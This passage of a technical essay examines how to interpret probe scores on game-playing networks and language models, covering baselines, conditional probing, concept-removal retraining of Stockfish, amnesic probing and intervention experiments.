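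Garg ran into this problem with probes that predict a user's gender or education from a language model's activations. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation was already 92–98% accurate. For gender, the published probe was 2 points better than this classifier and had a normalised score of 0.27. For education, it was 1 point worse and had a normalised score of −0.24. Garg relies on the raw scores in such cases. Averaging normalised gains over many concepts is also risky, because a normalised gain can't rise above 1 but can fall far below −1.

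The normalised gain also depends heavily on the baseline. In Garg's Othello experiment, a non-linear probe correctly classified 89% of squares as black, white or empty. A baseline that used only the square and the move number reached 62%, which gives a normalised gain of 0.72. A richer baseline, which also used which player had placed each disc and when but ignored flips, reached 80% and lowered the normalised gain to 0.45. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe on the network had a normalised gain of 0.92 even over the richer baseline.

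### When a perfect score is impossible

Dividing by 1 − s_base assumes that a perfect score is possible. For engine-defined concepts it is, at least in principle, as long as the input contains everything the engine's code uses. The strength of the players, however, is only partly visible in their moves, and labels from human experts may be inconsistent. For such concepts the 1 should give way to an upper reference, s_upper:

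(s_trained − s_base) / (s_upper − s_base).

One can estimate it by training a model to predict the concept from the input, but Pálsson and Björnsson warn that this would probably take a larger model and more data than a probe.

An undertrained dedicated model makes the probed network look better than it is. Suppose a probe for playing strength scores 0.40 on untrained networks and 0.80 on the trained one. If the best possible score is 0.85, the trained network has achieved 89% of the possible gain. If the dedicated model reaches only 0.82 and that score is used as the maximum, the figure rises to 95%. A dedicated model that scores below the probe on the trained network can't serve as an upper limit.

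For engine-defined concepts, the upper reference is already known to be 1, so the dedicated model is used instead to check the training data. If it learns the concept well from the probe's training positions, the labels are learnable and there are enough of them, so a low probe score must have another cause.

### Three worked concepts

The scores in this table are invented. They come from one layer, with five untrained networks and three trained ones.

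| Concept and measure | Board encoding | Untrained, average | Trained, average | Gain over untrained | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material difference (r²) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| In check (rescaled accuracy) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Pawns on the same colour as a bishop (r²) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The normalised gain of 0.50 for material means very little, because its standard error is about 0.28 if the trained and untrained averages each have a standard error of 0.005. The scores support at most the claim that the layer preserves material in a form that a linear probe can read, as the board encoding and untrained networks also do. They give no reason to think that training made material easier to read.

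Suppose that when probed for the concept of check, the untrained networks score 0.42, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.48, and the trained ones score 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. The average gain from training is then 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.012 from differences between networks. The trained networks beat the board encoding by an average of 0.60, of which 0.10 comes from the untrained architecture and 0.50 from training.

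The control task still has to rule out memorisation by the probe. Suppose it uses arbitrary pairs of squares, like the control for knight checks, and probes score 0.42 on it with the untrained networks and 0.40 with the trained ones. Selectivity then rises from 0.03 before training to 0.55 after it. Training has therefore not simply made arbitrary pairs of squares easier to memorise.

The researcher can then claim that, on positions like those tested, training made "in check" much easier for a linear probe to read at this layer than in the board encoding or in untrained networks. The probe may still be reading something that nearly always accompanies check, and the result does not prove that the network computes check as a separate step. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a distinct kind of mistake in which researchers measure whether a concept is linearly decodable and then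 claim that the network computes it.

For the concept about pawns and bishops, the researcher can say only that they found little linearly decodable information at the layer using this kind of probe and this much data. The probe's sparsity penalty could be the reason. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that signals a possible queen capture by activating one channel at the queen's square. That channel contains all the information, but a sparse probe might give weight only to squares where captures are common. Summing each channel over the board before fitting the probe would test for this, because a single weight would then cover all 64 squares.

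If that fails, the next step is to try a small non-linear probe on both the trained and untrained networks. A high score on only the trained network would suggest that training had made the concept available in a non-linear form. High scores on both would show only that the probe could compute the concept from board information preserved in the activations.

### When a baseline scores higher, or the score falls with depth

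Other patterns are harder to interpret, because several explanations can produce the same scores.

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained above trained | Chance, or a penalty that suits one network better | Standardise the activations, widen the range of penalties and add networks |
| Untrained above trained | Training moved the concept into another form | Try a small non-linear probe and labels such as "mine" and "yours" |
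| Untrained above trained | Training discarded the information | See whether flexible probes also fail on the trained layer |
| Input above every layer | The layers lost some information but made other information easier to read | Give one probe the input and the layer together |
| Input above every layer | The layers made nothing about the concept easier to read | The same test, in which adding the layer should not help |
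| Early peak, then a fall | Later layers dropped the concept or stored it non-linearly | Compare linear and flexible probes at each layer |
| Early peak, then a fall | Only the part readable from the input faded | Check whether each layer still improves a probe that also has the input |
| Early peak, then a fall | The architecture makes the concept harder to read with depth | Check whether scores on untrained networks fall at the same layers |

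Results from flexible probes need the most care. Success on a late layer may mean only that the layer still encodes the board, so untrained networks need the same test. Failure could come from too little training data. Failure is better evidence that the layer has lost the information if a probe of the same kind can learn the concept from the board encoding with the same number of positions.

Subtracting the input probe's r² from the layer probe's r² can hide what the layer adds, and a probe given both the input and the layer avoids this problem. Suppose that 60% of the variance in mobility depends on where each piece stands, that the other 40% depends on which pieces block one another, and that the two parts are uncorrelated. A linear probe on the input captures only the first part, so its r² is 0.6. If a layer keeps only the second part, in a form that a linear probe can read, the r² for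 the layer is 0.4. The gain over the input is −0.2, even though the layer makes readable exactly the part that the input probe misses. A probe given both would have an r² of 1.0, which is 0.4 higher than the input probe's.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method for language models. It subtracts the score of a probe on the baseline alone from that of a probe on the baseline and a layer together. An ordinary comparison suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. Conditional probing removed most of this apparent decline. The layers were losing information that the word embeddings already contained, while information not available from the embeddings lasted much deeper into the network. For sentiment and the names of people and places, the method did not change the trend.

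Lomasov and colleagues found a decline in the deeper layers of a chess network with all three of their probing methods, and conditional probing could test what it means. If adding a layer's activations to the board encoding improves a probe by about the same amount at every depth, the network has lost only details that were already readable from the board. An improvement that shrinks with depth would fit their interpretation better, though the network could still have stored the concepts non-linearly.

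Garg's Othello experiment used the method to confirm a negative result. A linear probe on the moves without flips identified 76.8% of squares as black, white or empty. Adding the network's activations gave 76.7%, so they added no information the probe could use for these labels. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", adding the activations raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%.

With AlphaZero, the combined probe would have 7,616 + 16,384 = 24,000 inputs, so it could overfit more easily and would need its own penalty. An untrained layer can also improve on the board encoding, so the researcher should measure the effect of training as the trained layer's improvement minus the untrained layer's.

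### Why zero gain does not mean that the network ignores the concept

If a concept is already easy to read from the input, the network can use it without making it any easier to read. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from a set of human concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. But an unpenalised linear probe can read material perfectly from the board encoding, so a probe of the network's layers could never show a gain over the input for material.

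Training can also reorganise a concept without changing the probe's score. If the network's training concentrates information about material in a few activations, an unpenalised probe with plenty of data scores 1 both before and after, and only a probe with little data would show the difference. A zero gain therefore means only that this probe, with this amount of data, predicts the concept no better after the network's training than before.

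## Whether corrected scores show what a network relies on

A probe's gain over an untrained network shows only whether training made a concept easier to read from the activations, and the network can still ignore that concept. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change something, such as the training data or the activations, and see whether the play changes. Pálsson and Björnsson did this with Stockfish and compared the results with probe scores.

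### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson trained the evaluation network of Stockfish 15.1 from scratch on positions generated by Leela. They trained one regular network on the whole dataset and six restricted networks, each without any position that contained one particular concept. Four of the concepts are advantages that only one side has: a queen, a pair of rooks, a pair of bishops or a pair of knights. The fifth is opposite-coloured bishops. The sixth is having exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept they made up and expected not to matter.

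Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), explains that the training program skipped every position with the concept and replaced it in the batch with another position. The restricted networks therefore trained on batches of the same size as the regular network's, but with a different mix of positions. Removing even the most common concept excluded less than 14% of the dataset.

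Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths. If a player scores a share p of the points, the Elo gap is

400 × log₁₀((1 − p)/p),

so a score of 45.51% corresponds to a gap of about 31 points. Pálsson and Björnsson took the Elo loss as the importance of the concept.

| Concept missing from training | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
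|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | 45.51% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair advantage | 46.91% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair advantage | 48.33% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair advantage | 48.57% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | 49.04% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 49.74% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The loss for the dark-square pawns is within the margin of error, which suggests that skipping positions does little harm by itself. The difference between rook pairs and knight pairs is also too small to support a conclusion. Pálsson and Björnsson describe one restricted network per concept, so these margins reflect only the number of games, not any differences between training runs.

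Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a linear model to each network's evaluations to estimate the value it gave each piece and see what the restricted networks had failed to learn. The network trained without queen advantages valued a queen at about half a pawn less than the regular network did. The network trained without bishop pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, but the one trained without knight pair advantages overvalued the second knight. Removing rook pair advantages hardly changed the value of a second rook, so the 11.7 points probably came from something else in the missing positions.

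### Which scores predicted the Elo loss

Pálsson and Björnsson probed the second layer of the regular, restricted and untrained networks on a million positions from human games. They used a linear ridge probe, an ensemble of decision trees, and the small neural probe from their autoencoder experiment.

They compared three scores with the Elo losses. The first was the accuracy on the regular network. The second was that accuracy minus the accuracy on the untrained network, and the third was that accuracy minus the accuracy on the network restricted for that concept. They also fitted a line to five concepts, used it to predict the Elo loss for the sixth, and repeated this for each concept. The table gives each score's correlation with the Elo loss, followed by the average error of these predictions in Elo points.

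| Score | Ridge | Decision trees | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular network | 0.69 / 9.61 | 0.68 / 9.77 | 0.73 / 8.84 |
| Regular minus untrained | 0.64 / 10.48 | 0.67 / 10.15 | 0.72 / 8.90 |
| Regular minus restricted | 0.83 / 5.68 | 0.87 / 5.83 | 0.92 / 3.68 |

The prediction errors should be compared with a baseline that guesses each concept's effect on performance from the average effect of the other five. This baseline has an error of 10.2 points. Predictions from raw probe accuracy reduce that error by at most 1.4 points. When the untrained network's score is subtracted from the ridge probe's accuracy, the resulting predictions are slightly worse than the baseline.

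Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the untrained baseline "did not prove helpful in our domain". Where retraining is possible, they recommend a neural probe and a comparison with the restricted network. They also warn against ranking concepts by accuracy alone. Their probes scored almost the same on bishop pairs and knight pairs, although losing the first concept lowered Elo by twice as much as losing the second.

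### How much six concepts can show

Correlations from six points are very uncertain. A standard approximation converts a correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.58 when n is 6. Converting the ends of the interval back gives these 95% ranges for the neural probe:

| Score | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regular network | 0.73 | −0.20 to 0.97 |
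| Regular minus untrained | 0.72 | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Regular minus restricted | 0.92 | 0.43 to 0.99 |

The data are therefore good evidence that the drop in the restricted network correlates with importance. They can't show that the untrained baseline is useless, since its true correlation with importance could be close to 1 or slightly negative.

The difference between 0.73 and 0.92 is also uncertain. It would be only 0.8 standard errors if the two estimates were independent. The real standard error is smaller because both estimates use the same six concepts, but the difference would reach the usual 5% significance level only if the two sets of probe scores correlated at about 0.91 or more. Given the reported correlations, that value can be at most 0.94.

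With independent estimates of the same size, about 20 concepts would be enough to reach that level. Pálsson reports that training each network takes roughly 12 hours on one graphics card, so 20 restricted networks would take about ten days, plus time for the games. That seems feasible for a network as small as Stockfish's.

A correlation is also an odd way to judge this baseline, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose the untrained network scored 0.60 on all six concepts. The baseline would be useful, since it would show that a trained score of 0.62 meant training had added almost nothing, but subtracting it would not affect the correlation. In this test the untrained baseline could help only if it differed between concepts in a way that tracked their importance.

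The restricted network has an advantage here because it supplies both the Elo loss and the correction. A bad training run could make the network play worse and also lower its probe scores, which would raise the correlation. The correction also saves little work, because a researcher who has already trained the restricted network can measure the Elo loss directly by playing the games.

### Readable, learned and used

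Even with hundreds of concepts, probe scores on the untrained network might be poor predictors of how much the trained network relies on each concept, because a network can rely heavily on a concept, such as material, that a probe could already read before training.

Stockfish's network probably depends on material. Pálsson fitted a linear model that predicts the network's evaluation from the 13 terms of Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation. He then divided the credit among the terms using Shapley values, which average each term's contribution over the possible orders of adding the terms. Material received 0.412, more than twice as much as any other term. These figures describe how the evaluation varies with material and don't come from an intervention, but it would be very surprising if a strong engine ignored material.

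The Elo loss measures how much weaker a network plays when it has never trained on positions with the concept, so it isn't a direct measure of use either. The network trained without queen advantages could still detect whether a queen was on the board, and its evaluation still depended on queens, but it had no training in valuing a queen when only one side had one.

Removing positions where only one side has a queen also deprives the network of most examples of a queen fighting against other pieces. In such positions, the other side often has two rooks or several minor pieces for the queen, or is simply losing. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that removing correlated concepts may have done unintended harm. They checked that every phase of the game remained well represented, but a stricter control would remove equally many positions with the same number of pieces and a similar material difference,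 chosen without regard to the concept.

The loss also depends on how often the concept occurs. A network may rely completely on a concept when it is present, but the loss will be small if such positions are rare in games. The search can also hide a wrong evaluation by continuing to a later position that the network evaluates correctly.

Training can change a network's behavior without changing how well probes perform on it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compared a small language model before and after reinforcement learning on a game. Linear probes for the strategic situation scored an AUROC of 0.686 before training and 0.684 after. Both before and after training, probes could perfectly read whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether a move was legal. So any change in the model's play did not require these properties to become easier to read.

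The paper also reports that probes averaged 0.50 on permuted labels, and cites this as evidence that the probes were too weak to produce high scores by themselves. If the labels were permuted example by example, the conclusion doesn't follow, for the same reason as with the random targets in the AlphaZero study.

### Testing the play in Hex

A network's behaviour is a more direct test of what it relies on. For each concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 Hex boards that the player can win only by using the concept. For the bridge, they placed its two pieces at random and connected them to the player's edges. They then extended the opponent's chains up to the bridge, so that the opponent wins if the player doesn't answer an attack on it. For dead and captured cells, the network passes if it avoids filling them while playing out the game against itself.

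By the end of training, the network could use all the concepts that help to connect pieces, including both ladder patterns. Selectivity for the ladders was low, however, because probes could also detect them on shuffled boards. Anyone who treated selectivity as a measure of use would have concluded that the network did not use the ladders.

The network never fully learned to avoid dead cells, and it still wasted moves in about a quarter of the dead-cell tests. Probe scores for dead and captured cells were also lower, so the two methods agree here. Lovering and colleagues suggest that training does little to discourage wasted moves that don't change the result.

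Lovering and colleagues also compared when the behavioural and probe scores first rose by 5% during training, and the behavioural scores rose first. The search can find the winning reply by trying moves, so this order doesn't show that the network used a concept before representing it. They think the search finds the concepts first, and the network learns them later as it learns to predict the search's choices. Tests of the policy network without search are therefore better evidence about what the network itself uses.

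Passing a test still doesn't show that the network used the concept being tested. Lovering and colleagues point out that a network could pass all the tests for connecting patterns by following one rule, which is to block the opponent's chain when it is about to win. They found different pass rates for different concepts, which a single rule wouldn't obviously explain. But they didn't check whether a network that fails to recognise a bridge on a particular board also fails to use it there.

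### Erasing a concept from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed such an experiment for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). It removes a concept from the activations of a finished network, so it needs no retraining:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on one layer. Call its weights w.
2. Remove the part of every activation vector z that lies along w, which gives z′ = z − [(w·z)/(w·w)]w.
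3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure how its output changes.
5. Compare this with the effect of removing equally many random directions.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It would suit the concept of material well, because it can test whether a chess network relies on a concept even if training isn't what made the concept readable.

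INLP can remove too much. Suppose a layer has two activations, c + n and n. Here c is 1 when the side to move is in check and −1 otherwise, with both equally common, and n is an unrelated property with an average of zero. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which gives c exactly, so INLP removes the direction (1, −1). What remains is proportional to the sum of the activations, c + 2n, from which a probe can still predict check to some extent. A second round of INLP therefore removes the rest, and any loss of playing strength could then come from losing n.

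Mean projection removes only the direction between the average activations with and without the concept. In the example this direction is (1, 0), so the first activation becomes constant and the second still holds n. One round is therefore enough to remove everything about check. LEACE removes all linear information about the concept while changing the activations as little as possible, so it would leave n in both of them.

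*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested these methods on language models. In two of its three cases, removing random directions hurt the main task more than INLP did, which leaves little reason to attribute INLP's effect to the erased property. Removing random directions never hurt more than mean projection or LEACE did. The paper also gave the altered models the correct value of the erased property as an extra input. Performance should then recover if the damage came from losing that property. It recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP.

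These methods remove the information that a linear probe can detect, but later layers may still recover the concept from a non-linear trace. Pálsson and Björnsson cite this finding from the original work on amnesic probing. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who showed that removal guided by a probe can destroy other useful features, because the probe relies on features that merely accompany the concept.

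Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can't simply be reused to test what a network relies on. *Amnesic Probing* explains that erasing what the control probe found also erases word identity, which a language model needs for almost everything. In chess, if the control task gave each king square a random label, erasing the directions that predict those labels would remove information about where the king stands. The network would probably play worse, but that would be little evidence of whether it relies on some other concept.

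### Interventions in game networks

In Othello, probes found information that the network uses. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) edited the activations so that the probes would read a different board, then checked whether the model predicted the legal moves for that board. On 1,000 test samples, the number of wrong moves was close to zero, even after several edits at once. The paper also counted the errors without an edit as a baseline, since many moves are legal on both boards.

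In chess, by contrast, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) concludes that the board read by a probe has only a weak causal link to the model's prediction. The paper studied models trained on lists of chess moves and searched for legal sequences after which a model would predict an illegal move. Choosing sequences to mislead the board probe was not an effective way to cause illegal predictions, and training the model and the probe together hardly improved the legality of the model's moves. When a sequence did cause an illegal prediction, the board read by the probe tended to be closer to the truth than the predicted move was. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from Othello, because the paper changed the input moves instead of editing the board inside the model.

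Interventions need baselines as much as probes do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a study outside games, removed features from a model and measured both the probe's reading and the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen only for their alignment with the probe shifted the reading by 0.24, compared with 0.05 for features that the model also used. But the features most closely aligned with the probe had a much weaker effect on behaviour. A large change in the probe's reading can therefore show that an edit acted along the probe's direction without showing that the network depends on that direction.

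*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared removing probe directions with removing random directions in networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. The most accurate probes did not identify the states or directions that mattered most. The measured effect also depended heavily on the choice of outcome. Switching off one of the maze network's two streams of activations reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points but barely changed accuracy on single cells, so the stream would have seemed unimportant if only single cells had been checked.

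Another Sudoku study, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), used a second cell in the same puzzle as a control. It chose boards with two cells that each had only one possible digit left, then set the neurons tied to one of them to their average output. General damage to the network would have affected both cells. In the targeted cell, the probability of the correct digit fell by 0.59, and its logit, the raw score behind the probability, fell by 11.4. The logit for the other cell rose by 0.66.

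In chess, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* combined probes on trained and random networks with interventions on the same positions. It studied 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer of Leela but not in the final output. Probes for the player's next move after the opponent's reply were up to 79% accurate on these puzzles, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solves. Probes on the random network also scored lower on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the 11-point difference may come from the positions being harder for any probe.

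The interventions showed that this look-ahead information still affected Leela's output in the forgotten puzzles, even though Leela would have chosen a wrong move without any intervention. Cutting one attention head's connection between the landing squares of the later move and the first often lowered the log-odds of the correct move. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, this cut had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

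The paper attributes the wrong choices mainly to a preference for safe play in the late layers. It tests this by shifting the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this shift, Leela chose the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the shift improved results far more than random shifts did. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. A preference that the look-ahead probes were never trained to detect had decided many of these moves.
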